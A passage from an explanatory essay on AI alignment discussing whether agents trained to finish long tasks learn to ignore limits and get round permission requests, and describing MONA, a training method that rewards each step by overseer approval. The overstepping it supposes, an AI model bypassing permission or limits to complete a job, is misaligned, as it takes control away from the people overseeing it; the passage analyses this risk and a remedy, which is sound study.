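Critics answer that customers want limits as well. Companies restrict what their employees can spend and sign, partly because even well-meaning people make mistakes, and the same reason applies to an AI. A programming agent of roughly human ability that cares only about the quality of its code should lose little by ignoring everything else. This answer is weaker for superintelligent systems. People would want to give them wider tasks and more authority, and companies racing to build them might decide that safety was too expensive. Neither side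 has much direct evidence, because nobody has watched highly capable agents with and without limits compete.

There is better evidence that developers want AIs that can stay on long tasks, since the length of task that models can finish has risen steeply. To finish a long job, an agent has to get round obstacles, and having to ask permission is an obstacle to finishing. Training that rewards only the final result may therefore weaken an agent's respect for limits. But the agent may persist only until the job is done.

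Developers can also reward an agent for something other than the final result. A method called MONA rewards the agent for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's opinion of the step, but not for later results. The agent then gains nothing from a trick that takes several steps to work, unless the overseer approves of each step. However, an overseer may reject a good plan because they can't see why it would work, and would have rejected many of the best moves of the chess program Stockfish for that reason.
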